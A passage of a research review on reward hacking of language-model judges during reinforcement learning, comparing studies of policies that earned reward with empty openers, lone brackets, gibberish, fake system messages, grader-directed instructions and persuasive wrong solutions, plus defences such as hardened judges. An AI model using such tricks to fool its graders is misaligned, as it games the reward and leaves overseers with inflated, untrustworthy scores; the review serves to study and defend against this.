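Li and colleagues also trained a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, against the same judge, and it was less affected, with 96, 164 and 191 false positives across three seeds. These counts are weak evidence of hacking, because all three are below the paper's own threshold for collapse and a judge will wrongly accept some honest attempts in any run of 8,000 outputs. Li and colleagues nevertheless take them as a sign that reward hacking persists at the larger scale. Zhao and colleagues' policy also had 7 billion parameters, and it collapsed almost completely. The two experiments used different judges, questions and algorithms, any of which might explain the different results.

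In two further experiments, a judge's resistance to a fixed list of strings was a poor guide to whether training against it would collapse. Li and colleagues had collected a large pool of short strings that fool general-purpose judges. General-Verifier resisted them better than any other judge tested, and no string in the pool fooled it on any MATH or AIME problem. Yet all five training runs against it collapsed, and about half of all outputs were false positives. For more than 96% of problems on the three maths benchmarks, at least one string from the pool fooled Omni-Judge. Training against Omni-Judge did not collapse, however, because the small policy never wrote the strings that work on it, and Omni-Judge rejected the blanks and gibberish that the policy did write.

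### Why a judge might accept an empty answer

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that large judges solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own solution instead of with the response. Because the two match, the judge answers yes. The researchers had noticed Claude 4 doing this occasionally and other models less often.

The effect of deleting the question supports them, since a judge can't solve a problem it isn't given. The reasoning results above also support them, although Zhao and colleagues don't make this argument. When the judges reason first, all four accept empty answers most often on GSM8K, less often on MATH and least often on AIME, which matches how often they would be able to solve the problems. Llama-3-8B can work out a grade-school sum and find that it agrees with the reference, but it will rarely get an AIME problem right.

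The hypothesis doesn't explain the immediate verdicts nearly as well. Without reasoning, Llama-3-8B accepted empty answers on 82% of AIME problems, slightly more than on GSM8K. A model of that size is unlikely to have solved those problems before producing its first word. Some judges may lean towards yes when the response contains nothing to compare.

General-Verifier's written reasoning shows a closely related failure in Li and colleagues' runs. When the policy's solution broke off before reaching an answer, the verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then approved the response, even though its standard prompt includes an instruction not to solve the question. This is the most direct evidence available, but it concerns one judge and mostly truncated solutions, not responses containing only an opener.

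Experiments with factual questions offer indirect support. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against whatever reference they saw. This should not affect a judge that only compares the response with the reference. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mainly because it rejected responses that matched the new reference. The drop almost disappeared when the substitute matched the judge's own answer. Larger models within a family were no better, and sometimes worse. So judges draw on their own knowledge even when told to grade against a reference.

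This study did not test empty answers, and the typical mistake was rejecting a correct answer. Some reasoning models were exceptions. GPT-5 lost only about two points on the same science questions, and a version of Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering lost 14, compared with 49 for the ordinary version.

The layout of the prompt might matter as well. In the prompt that Zhao and colleagues gave to general-purpose judges, the reference answer comes directly after the response. If the response is "Thought process:", the judge could mistake the reference answer for the end of the solution. This is speculation, and the experiment without questions counts against it for maths. Deleting the question eliminated the false positives on GSM8K, even though the opener and the reference were still side by side. The layout could still contribute on NaturalReasoning, where the judge accepted half of the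 empty answers even without the question.

### Training judges to reject empty answers

To address this, Zhao and colleagues trained judges on examples of the failure. They took 20,000 questions from an existing dataset of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. A typical example reads "To solve the question, we start by understanding the relationship between multiples and factors." They added these examples to the original dataset and fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on it, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which they named Master-RM.

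The new judges accepted the ten strings 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and at most 5.4% of the time for any string on any benchmark. None of these strings had appeared in the added examples. The judges had also not become harsh in general. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human verdicts at a kappa of 0.90, up from 0.80 for the model it started from.

It is less clear how much of this is due to the truncated answers. Multi-sub RM, the judge at the bottom of the earlier table, was trained on the same 160,000 graded responses without the 20,000 truncated answers, and it already averaged 1.1%. Most of the improvement over an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B therefore seems to come from training the model to grade answers. That training can't be a sufficient defence, because General-Verifier is also a specialised grader. The truncated answers did help on NaturalReasoning, where Multi-sub RM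 still accepted 5.2% of the strings on average.

Li and colleagues later tried their larger pool of strings on the 7-billion-parameter Master-RM. Depending on the benchmark, at least one string fooled it on 2% to 10% of problems, almost the same as for Multi-sub RM. Those rates are still low, since a string has to work on many problems to be worth learning for a policy. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat the collapsed training run with Master-RM as the judge, which is the larger gap in the evidence. They tested it on fixed strings and ordinary responses.

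As a defence, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers, and the rest were a mix of strings from their pool, realistic wrong answers, and plausible solutions with strings embedded in them. On strings it hadn't seen, the judge's false-positive rate fell from 98% to 0.4%, and it still accepted 99.9% of correct answers. They then repeated the training runs with this hardened judge, again using ten seeds for each benchmark.

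| Benchmark and judge | Collapsed runs | Median false positives | Mean false positives | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, original | 5 of 10 | 168 | 655 | 15.4% |
| MATH, hardened | 0 of 10 | 40 | 42 | 19.0% |
| GSM8K, original | 3 of 10 | 86 | 665 | 6.2% |
| GSM8K, hardened | 0 of 10 | 17 | 27 | 12.8% |

This is much better evidence than a static test, because the policy could search for new weaknesses during training and found none that earned reward. Accepted blanks fell from 11,594 to 74. One extreme run raises the GSM8K mean so much that the medians are the fairer comparison, and they still fall by more than three quarters.

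Even with the hardened judge, responses shrank below 30 words in two of the ten MATH runs, and one GSM8K run ended with empty outputs despite only 68 false positives. Some of the shrinkage must have a cause other than the judge accepting blank responses, perhaps instability in training such a small policy. Response length alone is therefore poor evidence of reward hacking, though a sudden drop is a good reason to stop a run and read the outputs.

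The choice of examples also matters. Li and colleagues reduced Omni-Judge's false-positive rate on unseen strings from 30% to 4% when they hardened it with ten strings spread across all the types in their pool. Hardening it with 50 strings, most of them from two types, raised the rate to 99.9%. Each figure comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact numbers may not repeat, but a developer would need to test a hardened judge on types of string that it wasn't trained on.

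Even the successful version, the hardened Qwen3-30B, can still be fooled. Li and colleagues ran their search again and obtained 3,954 new strings. On 10.25% of problems, at least one of these strings fooled the model. A policy would gain little from any one of them in a 500-step run. It is unknown whether a longer run or a more capable policy would find something better.

A simpler precaution is to have a program reject any response without a final answer before the judge sees it. Li and colleagues did not evaluate this, but it would catch every blank response and bare opener. The policy would then have to write some answer, and could cheat only by attaching a persuasive string to a wrong one. Li and colleagues tested this kind of cheating on fixed examples. With the original Qwen3-30B as judge, at least one string caused the judge to accept a wrong answer on 23% of problems, compared with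 58% for Omni-Judge and none for Master-RM.

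## A more accurate answer checker that was easier to exploit

A program placed ahead of the judge can also approve answers instead of screening them out. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang and colleagues let a rule-based checker accept every maths answer it recognised as correct and sent only its rejections to a judge, hoping to keep the rule's reliability while recovering the correct answers it missed. Fine-tuning the judge made it more accurate, but a policy trained against the fine-tuned judge learned to answer with a single bracket or with gibberish.

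### Correct answers that rules reject

Huang and colleagues first measured how often rule-based checkers make mistakes. They took 1,000 questions from each of four maths datasets, collected responses from four language models, and had GPT-4o label each response by comparing it with the reference answer. Two people labelled 200 of the responses and agreed closely with GPT-4o (a kappa of 0.93). *Precision* is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and *recall* is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

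All three rule-based checkers had a precision of about 99%, but the 86% recall given earlier is the average for only the simplest one, a string matcher from the training library VERL. The other two, from Alibaba's Qwen team and Hugging Face, can parse LaTeX, the notation in which models write mathematics, and averaged 92% and 93%. All three did worst on Skywork-OR1, the dataset with the hardest and most varied questions, where the string matcher accepted only 78% of correct answers. One question was how many points inside an *n*-sided polygon lie where two diagonals cross. The reference answer was $C_n^4$, and a rule-based checker rejected $\frac{n(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)}{24}$, which is the same expression written out.

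These datasets are also an easy test, because their makers mostly chose questions with short answers that a rule could check. On WebInstruct-Verified, which includes physics and finance, the three checkers' recall was between 35% and 58%.

Recall also falls as the models being checked get stronger. Hugging Face's checker accepted about 92% of the correct answers from two reasoning models, noticeably less than for weaker models. Huang and colleagues explain that only strong models can solve some problems whose answers take complicated forms. A policy that improves during training therefore produces more of the answers that rules handle badly.

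Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which correcting these rejections raised a policy's average benchmark score from 51.8 to 54.5. They also cite an audit that found a rare error of the opposite kind, in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

### A judge for the rejected answers

In the hybrid design, Hugging Face's checker examines each answer first, and any answer it accepts earns the reward. If the checker rejects an answer, a judge compares it with the reference and makes the final decision. The first judge was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out its reasoning before deciding. On the test responses, adding this judge raised average recall from 93% to 96% and kept precision at 98%.

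The hybrid gives the judge fewer answers to check and so fewer chances to misjudge ordinary ones, but it does not protect against exploits. It accepts an answer if either the rule or the judge does, so anything that fools the judge also fools the hybrid. When the rule rejects a string of nonsense, the hybrid sends it to the judge.

When the judge overturned one of the rule's rejections, it was right 68% of the time, and it recovered only 49% of the correct answers that the rule had missed. It also tended to overthink. To improve it, Huang and colleagues had a much larger model answer 1,000 new questions eight times each. The small judge graded these answers repeatedly, and the researchers kept the gradings that agreed with GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the judge on about 20,000 of these gradings raised its precision on the rejected answers from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%. When the judge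 was used without the rule, its recall on all responses rose from 76% to 91%.

The fine-tuned judge was the better checker by all of these measures. However, its training answers all came from a capable model trying to solve the problem, so the judge probably saw few that were not real attempts.

### Training with each version of the judge

Huang and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO on the maths dataset DeepScaleR, without a KL penalty. At each iteration, the policy generated eight responses to each of 1,024 prompts. To check the rewards, they had the policy answer 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint and used GPT-4o as the gold evaluator. They also tried General-Verifier, the specialised grader, as the judge. The table gives the average score on six maths benchmarks at each run's best checkpoint.

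| Source of reward | Best average score |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 |
| Rule and untrained judge | 57.3 |
| Rule and General-Verifier | 57.0 |
| Rule and fine-tuned judge | 55.6 |

The untrained judge added 2.3 points and increased training time by about a quarter. The fine-tuned judge added almost nothing, and its score of 55.6 overstates how well the run went because it comes from the best checkpoint. Near iteration 450 of that run, after the policy had written roughly 3.7 million responses, the training reward suddenly rose well above what GPT-4o would have given. Benchmark accuracy then fell and the training collapsed. In the other runs, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades.

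A best-checkpoint score can hide this kind of failure almost completely. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the exploited run scored 58.1 and the run with the untrained judge scored 58.3. The exploited run's best checkpoint had the highest score of any run, 77.5%, on AMC 2023, one of the six benchmarks. But AMC 2023 has only 40 problems, and the policy had attempted each of them once. When Huang and colleagues later averaged 32 attempts per problem, the exploited run's overall lead over the run with the rule shrank from 3.0 points to 0.6.

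That first version also shows that the untrained judge's lead over the rule depended partly on how the benchmarks were graded. The lead was 3.2 points when a rule graded the final test and 2.0 points when GPT-4o did.

The fine-tuned judge also failed on two other datasets. On Skywork-OR1, its reward diverged from GPT-4o's grades at about step 400. The policy's best average was 55.5, compared with 58.7 for the rule alone and 60.6 with General-Verifier. On WebInstruct-Verified, the reward diverged at about step 200, and the gap grew to around 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. That policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, down from 36.4% before training. The policy trained with the rule alone scored 41.4%, and the one trained with General-Verifier scored 45.0%.

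So the exploit was not limited to one dataset. The comparison of the judge before and after fine-tuning is weaker evidence, because Huang and colleagues report only one run with the original judge, on DeepScaleR.

### How a bracket became a correct answer

Most of the exploits were either a single symbol, such as "{", or a long run of meaningless characters. Huang and colleagues print the judge's reasoning for an example of each.

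One question asked for the sum of 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, and the reference answer was 0.3. The policy submitted only "{". The judge described this as a set containing the single element 0.3, equivalent to the number itself, and accepted it. The judge must have supplied the 0.3, either from the reference or by doing the sum. General-Verifier made a similar mistake when it completed truncated solutions in the experiments described earlier.

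In the other example, the reference answer was 2039191 and the policy submitted a string of random characters. In its reasoning, the judge copied out the string and stopped without comparing it to the reference answer. In the next sentence, it declared the two answers mathematically equivalent.

How the policy first produced "{" is unclear. LaTeX often uses curly brackets, including around the final answer, so a badly formed answer could easily leave one on its own. The judge would only have to accept a few of these answers for GRPO to start making them more common.

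### Thirteen kinds of trick answer

After finding these exploits, Huang and colleagues wrote 13 kinds of trick answers to test a range of judges. None contained a solution. They included lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages, bare claims that the answer had been verified, and instructions to the grader. Each judge saw one trick answer of each kind for 471 DeepScaleR problems.

Most of the judges were *generative*, which here means they write out their reasoning before the verdict, while *discriminative* judges output only the verdict. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a family of discriminative judges to label responses "correct" or "incorrect". The table compares the four judges that Huang and colleagues also used in training. Precision and recall are measured on answers that the rule had rejected.

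| Judge | Precision | Recall | Tricks accepted, average | Tricks accepted, worst kind | Exploited in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 68% | 49% | 12.3% | 25.5% | No |
| Fine-tuned judge | 73% | 62% | 18.8% | 35.0% | Yes |
| General-Verifier | 90% | 86% | 7.7% | 28.5% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 90% | 78% | 0.4% | 1.1% | No |

Fine-tuning made the small judge more accurate on real answers but easier to fool overall. It accepted fake system messages 32.5% of the time, up from 1.7%, and lone symbols 29.5% of the time, up from 23.6%. It accepted gibberish 10.6% of the time, down from 20.8%, but gibberish was still one of the two things the policy learned to write.

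The versions of Qwen2.5 specialised for maths accepted more tricks than the general versions of the same size. At 1.5 billion parameters, the maths model accepted 23.7% and the general model 6.2%. At 72 billion, the rates were 12.0% and 1.2%. The smallest maths model accepted an unsupported claim to have verified the answer 77.9% of the time.

### Judges that give only a verdict

The discriminative judges were by far the hardest to fool. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, accepted 0.1% of the tricks. Huang and colleagues suggest that judges that write out their reasoning are easier to fool because a trick can disrupt that reasoning. The two printed examples fit this explanation, since in both the judge's reasoning went wrong before it reached the verdict.

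They then trained a policy with xVerify-3B behind the rule. Through step 550, the gap between the training reward and GPT-4o's grades never exceeded 0.004. The policy's score on AIME 2024, the only benchmark reported for this run, fluctuated but rose from 6.9% at step 50 to 21.7% at step 550, above the 20.4% reached with the untrained judge. The fine-tuned judge had failed by iteration 450, so the new run was long enough for a useful comparison.

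This can't all be credited to the missing reasoning, because the xVerify judges also had much more varied training data. Chen and colleagues used 43,204 examples drawn from 15 language models and 17 benchmarks, with labels from GPT-4o and human annotators. They varied the form of the answers by rewriting expressions, wrapping them in symbols and changing the sentences around them. Such data could teach a judge to find an answer whatever its form and to notice when there isn't one. The fine-tuned judge learned from 1,000 questions in a single dataset, answered by a single model. It is also half the size of xVerify-3B.

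Giving an immediate verdict does not by itself protect a judge from exploitation. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the general-purpose judges Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B gave verdicts without reasoning and accepted most near-empty answers. Gupta and Joshi also cite training runs in which policies exploited judges that did not reason, regardless of the judge's size. The better hypothesis is that a verdict-only judge becomes robust when its training covers many forms of answer, but none of these studies trained the same model on the same data with and without reasoning.

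Dropping the reasoning can also make a judge less accurate. Huang and colleagues show a judge correctly accepting 45° for π/4 after writing out the conversion. General-Verifier, which reasons, recovered more of the answers the rule missed than xVerify-3B did, at the same precision. *SCI-Verifier* (2026) addresses the same kind of problem with a judge that reasons before grading scientific answers, which come in complex formats and many equivalent forms.

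Beyond a certain point, making a checker more accurate may not improve training much. Gupta and Joshi note that xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than Hugging Face's rule, but using it as the reward improved on the rule by only 0.8 points.

### Did fine-tuning create the weakness?

Fine-tuning may have made the judge exploitable, or the policy may have failed to find existing flaws in the untrained judge, which accepted about a fifth of the gibberish. Both runs began with the same policy, so its initial abilities can't explain why only one led to reward hacking, although Gupta and Joshi cite the study as evidence that a policy can't exploit an error it is unable to trigger. Chance might explain the difference, since each judge was used in only one run on DeepScaleR.

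The probe's averages don't show how often each judge accepts "{" alone, because they group it with commas, dashes and other symbols. Lyu and colleagues re-tested the two judges in 2026 and found that the fine-tuned one accepted "{" on 63% of problems and the untrained one on 13%. They also found that policies exploited both judges, but exploited the untrained one less often.

That difference could easily decide whether training reinforces the trick, because a bracket has to earn more reward than the policy's other responses to the same prompt. In the xVerify-3B run, which used the same policy and dataset, GPT-4o accepted about half of the policy's responses from step 250 onwards. A bracket accepted 63% of the time would score higher than an average honest attempt, while one accepted 13% of the time would usually score lower. This rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning turned a flaw that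 was rarely worth exploiting into one that often was. It doesn't explain the gibberish, which the judge accepted less often after fine-tuning. The policy may have found particular strings that worked better than random ones, or written gibberish mainly for problems it couldn't solve.

The same reasoning may help explain why training against General-Verifier did not collapse here but did in all five such runs in *AdvJudge-Zero*. The tiny policy in those runs solved few problems without tricks, so a trick had much less competition from correct answers.

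The comparison is also flawed because Huang and colleagues gave the two judges different prompts. The untrained judge was given only the reference and the policy's answer, and was told to reject nonsensical answers such as random strings. The fine-tuned judge was also given the question, but its prompt had no instruction about nonsensical answers. Its two main weaknesses were accepting a lone symbol and accepting random strings as correct answers.

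Showing the judge the question could also matter, as it did for near-empty answers. In Huang and colleagues' probe, untrained judges did not see the question, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted lone symbols only 0.4% of the time. With a prompt that included the question, it accepted two thirds of Zhao and colleagues' near-empty strings on average. The strings were not identical, but the gap is large. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found that judges were highly sensitive to the structure of their input.

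The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. General-Verifier was also given the question and was not exploited, and an instruction to reject nonsense can fail. In Lyu and colleagues' audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a much larger judge from 2026, was given exactly that instruction without the question and accepted "{" on 84.7% of problems. Qwen3.8-27B, given the same prompt, never accepted it. A proper test would give both versions of the small judge the same prompt and repeat each training run several times.

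The original runs used judges of at most 3 billion parameters, because Huang and colleagues considered models above 7 billion too slow for training at scale. Larger general-purpose judges did better in their probe, but Huang and colleagues did not train a policy against one. Their policy was always Qwen2.5-7B, and this limitation is common in the field. Gupta and Joshi found a Qwen model in 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy. Most of the evidence also concerns maths questions with short answers. The failure also occurred on WebInstruct-Verified, which covers other subjects, but those questions still have reference answers, and Li and colleagues found that judges generalise poorly from one domain to another.

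## Persuasive wrong solutions when the judge has no answer key

The judges that accepted "Thought process:" or a single bracket were given the correct answer. A judge without a reference answer has to decide from the solution alone, so a policy can also earn reward by making a wrong solution look right. This is harder to spot than a one-word response because the outputs still look like honest attempts.

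### A model trained on its own verdicts

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou (2026) used one model as both policy and judge, much as in the self-rewarding experiments of 2024. The main runs used Qwen3-4B on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. It then judged each answer based on the question, the final answer and a short account of the working. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones to the same question and trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

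Zhou also compared the final answers with the answer key. Neither the policy nor the judge had access to the key, and the comparison was not used in training. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, so exact matching is a reliable test of correctness.

The policy was weak by design. With its reasoning mode off, it had to return only a final answer and a brief trace, which kept its accuracy near 20%. The same model solves most such problems when it can reason first.

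| Full test set, average of three runs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Gap | 51 points | 74 points |

Most of the final gap existed before training, because the judge already accepted about two thirds of wrong answers. Training added 23 points. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded exact matches instead of the judge's verdicts, and the gap barely moved, so the added inflation came from training on the verdicts. Accuracy rose by only three points in that control, so the policy could learn little arithmetic in such a small run even with a perfect reward. The flat accuracy in the main runs therefore doesn't show that hacking displaced any learning.

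The outcome also varied between runs. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B, the judge's acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86% in three runs but did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five runs.

Zhou says the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong, and calls this bound "falsifiable". No experiment could refute it, since a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. The bound still helps show where hacking can do the most damage. When Qwen3-4B could reason, it solved 84% of a related set of problems before training, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

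### Wrong answers that convinced other judges

The policy made about as many mistakes after training as before, but the judge accepted more of them. The wrong solutions it accepted were cleanly structured but had incorrect arithmetic, and they were shorter on average than those it had accepted earlier. Gemma's outputs, by contrast, grew longer in the runs with inflation.

Zhou showed the same answers to judges not used in training. The figures below come from the run with the least inflation.

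| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

These errors fooled every judge Zhou tried, whereas a bracket fools only some. Using the unanimous panel as the training reward raised the panel's acceptance of wrong answers from 41% to 73%. Acceptance by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, also rose, from 56% to 85%, so the policy had apparently learned to persuade judges in general.

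Selecting outputs with a judge, without training, has a similar effect. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and kept one that the same model, acting as judge, accepted. The judge's acceptance rate exceeded the pass rate on hidden unit tests by 20 percentage points with one program per problem and by 59 points with 16 to choose from, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

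### Do judges score plausibility or correctness?

Zhou concludes that a judge shown a candidate answer "scores plausibility, not correctness". The main evidence is a comparison of remedies on a subset of 128 questions, where the judge accepted 89% of wrong answers after training. Telling it to solve the problem itself and reject when uncertain reduced this to 72%. When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and to accept only if the two matched, it accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, even though it could still see the policy's solution.

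A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems as a judge, so it should have accepted at most 7% of wrong answers. It accepted 72%, so it can't have been solving the problems independently. Zhou attributes this to anchoring, meaning that seeing an answer pulls the judge towards it.

Another possibility is that the judge never solved the problem. The standard prompt asks for the score before the explanation, so a judge that follows this order has to decide before it writes any working. Zhou also capped the output at 256 tokens. As a policy under similar restrictions, the same model got about a fifth of the answers right. When it had to commit to an answer as a judge, it was right 97% of the time, so it must have worked through the problems. The remedy therefore changed how much the judge reasoned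 as well as when it committed. An experiment to isolate anchoring would need to give both judges the same opportunity to reason.

The claim about plausibility is also too strong if taken literally. Before training, the judge accepted 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones, so correctness affected its verdicts. After training, that gap had shrunk from 31 points to 6. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* supports a more moderate version. Weak judges often accepted wrong answers that came with fluent reasoning, while strong judges made some use of the reasoning as evidence but could still be misled. Both the fluency and the factual accuracy of the reasoning influenced the verdicts. If a judge responds to both, training can raise the policy's score by improving whichever is easier.

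Zhou's remedy also worked as a training reward. Across three runs in which the judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The policy's accuracy stayed flat here too. But the judge must be able to solve the task. On the coding problems, committing to a solution first cut the gap from 38 to 23 points for Qwen3-8B but increased it from 59 to 64 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Because the judge compares the policy's answer with its own, the remedy is little help with an essay or a proof that has no single answer to match.

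### Judges that score each step

A *process reward model* scores the individual steps of a solution, so it might catch a bad step in a solution that is persuasive as a whole. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with GRPO on AIME 2024 problems, using only step scores as the reward.

One of the judges, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B, estimates how likely the solution is to succeed after each step, and its last estimate became the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy was writing elaborate solutions with faulty reasoning.

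To find out how much of this gain was style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems, changing the wording but keeping the mathematics. A judge of logic should give both versions the same score, so any drop measures what the wording was worth. The starting policy averaged 0.246 and the trained policy 0.641, but the rephrased solutions scored only 0.472. The share of the gain that disappeared was

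$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} = \frac{0.169}{0.395} \approx 43\%$$

The other 57% remained when the wording changed, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy on the training problems hardly improved. It could come from anything else the judge scores highly, such as the choice of method or the amount of detail.

Rephrasing could lower any solution's score. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, though, it lowered a larger Skywork judge's scores by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that the policy had learned wording that raised the judge's scores unusually much. The control is imperfect because the judge was a different size and Tiwari and colleagues did not rephrase the starting policy's AIME 2025 solutions. Still, a developer who saw a change of 0.02 would reasonably have concluded that style didn't matter.

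The second judge, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, looks for the first wrong step, and its lowest step score was used as the reward. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached 1.0 and accuracy fell to zero. The policy wrote only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Almost the same opener fooled judges with an answer key, but here it worked because a sentence with no mathematics contains no mathematical error. Tiwari and colleagues had also searched for token strings that would raise this judge's scores on flawed solutions and found none, but its resistance to that attack did not protect it in training. However, the policy could solve almost none of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reward instead.

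*Stop Summation* (2025) reports other policies that learned to think without solving anything, or to reply "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday." How a reward combines step scores can also create loopholes. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried a reward in which 40% depended on the share of steps marked correct and 60% on the final verdict. A solution with one bad step in five would earn 0.32 from the first part. Splitting the four good steps into 19 would raise that to 0.38 without changing the reasoning. Their policy learned to break simple operations into needless steps. When another formula divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put the whole solution into one step.

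Without rules on format, the policy also appended unrelated problems that it had already solved. The judge graded those problems and gave full marks.

Rahman and colleagues nevertheless got good results from their step judge once they banned extra content and used only its final verdict. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for exactly matching the answer key. The lead over that policy is doubtful, since each problem was attempted only once and three of the benchmarks have 40 problems or fewer, but the improvement over the starting policy is much too large to dismiss. The judge wrote out a reason for each step's verdict, and its training data came from 16 independent checks of every solution, with a majority vote on each step.

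It may also help to use step scores only early in training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), the step scores of a policy learning to edit video rose after update 30, but it completed fewer tasks because it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Lowering the judge's weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar failure, in which a policy's GSM8K accuracy fell from 71% to 31%. They report avoiding it by consulting the step judge only when every response in a group had failed.

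### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

A policy might produce persuasive errors just by becoming more capable, even if training never rewards persuasion. In *Variation in Verification*, Yefan Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's solutions without reference answers. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the judges showed the same trend. The researchers compared the models on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't come from testing the stronger model on an entirely different set of problems.

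Weak models often contradict themselves or make other visible errors. A strong model that overlooks a case early on tends to reason consistently from there, so its solution is coherent but reaches the wrong answer. Yefan Zhou and colleagues used a separate language model to confirm that visible errors become rarer as models get stronger.

This would weaken a policy's incentive to be right during training. If the judge accepted every correct solution, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong solutions would shrink from 0.68 to 0.17. The judges in this study wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so letting a judge reason first is not a sufficient defence when it can see the solution from the start.

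These results all come from outside training. Yefan Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than stages of one policy, and none of the models had learned from the judge's verdicts. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate how often a policy in training will fool its judge, but note that nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Chenyu Zhou's experiment comes close. The judge's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 65% to 91%, but the training method was DPO.

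### Checking the judge's own criticisms

Mathematical proofs should be hard for a judge with no reference, because there is no final answer to compare and one gap can invalidate pages of sound work. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek nevertheless trained a policy against such a judge and got strong results. The judge reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and scores the proof 1 if it is rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or 0 if it is fatally flawed.

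Shao and colleagues first rewarded the judge for matching scores from human experts. They noticed that this left a loophole, because the judge could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the faults. They therefore trained a second model to check whether each reported fault exists and justifies the score, and multiplied the judge's reward by the result. By the second model's ratings, the quality of the judge's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. (These ratings also supplied part of the reward, so the improvement is not independent evidence.)

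The policy had its own bad habit of declaring its proofs correct when the judge could easily find flaws. In the final design, it writes a proof followed by a critique of that proof, and earns

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,\bigl(1 - |s' - s|\bigr)\,m$$

where $s$ is the judge's score for the proof, $s'$ is the score the policy gives itself and $m$ is the quality of its critique. A worthless proof that the policy calls perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an honest and accurate critique earns 0.24, and a perfect proof that the policy correctly recognises earns 1.

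Shao and colleagues also retrained the judge as the policy improved. For each new proof, they generated many independent critiques, had the second model check the reported faults and used the confirmed ones to label the proof for this retraining. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

Human experts marked the competition proofs that had scored highest after an extensive search, and their marks are much better evidence than a high score from the judge. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 of the model's checks, so proofs at the top of the score range were mostly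 sound on these problems. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparable policy without the second model or with a fixed judge, so it is unclear which part of the design prevented hacking.

In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested some of these parts separately on 94 proofs their judge had not seen in training. Rewarding the judge only for correct verdicts raised the share of invalid proofs it rejected from 52% to 67%, and rewarding sound criticisms as well raised it to 72%. After further changes to the training data, the share was 77%. Accepting a proof only if all eight separate passes approved it then raised the share to 85%, while the share of valid proofs accepted fell only from 81% to 79%. Requiring unanimity helped Chenyu Zhou's panel much less. That panel was prompted to give a score before any explanation.

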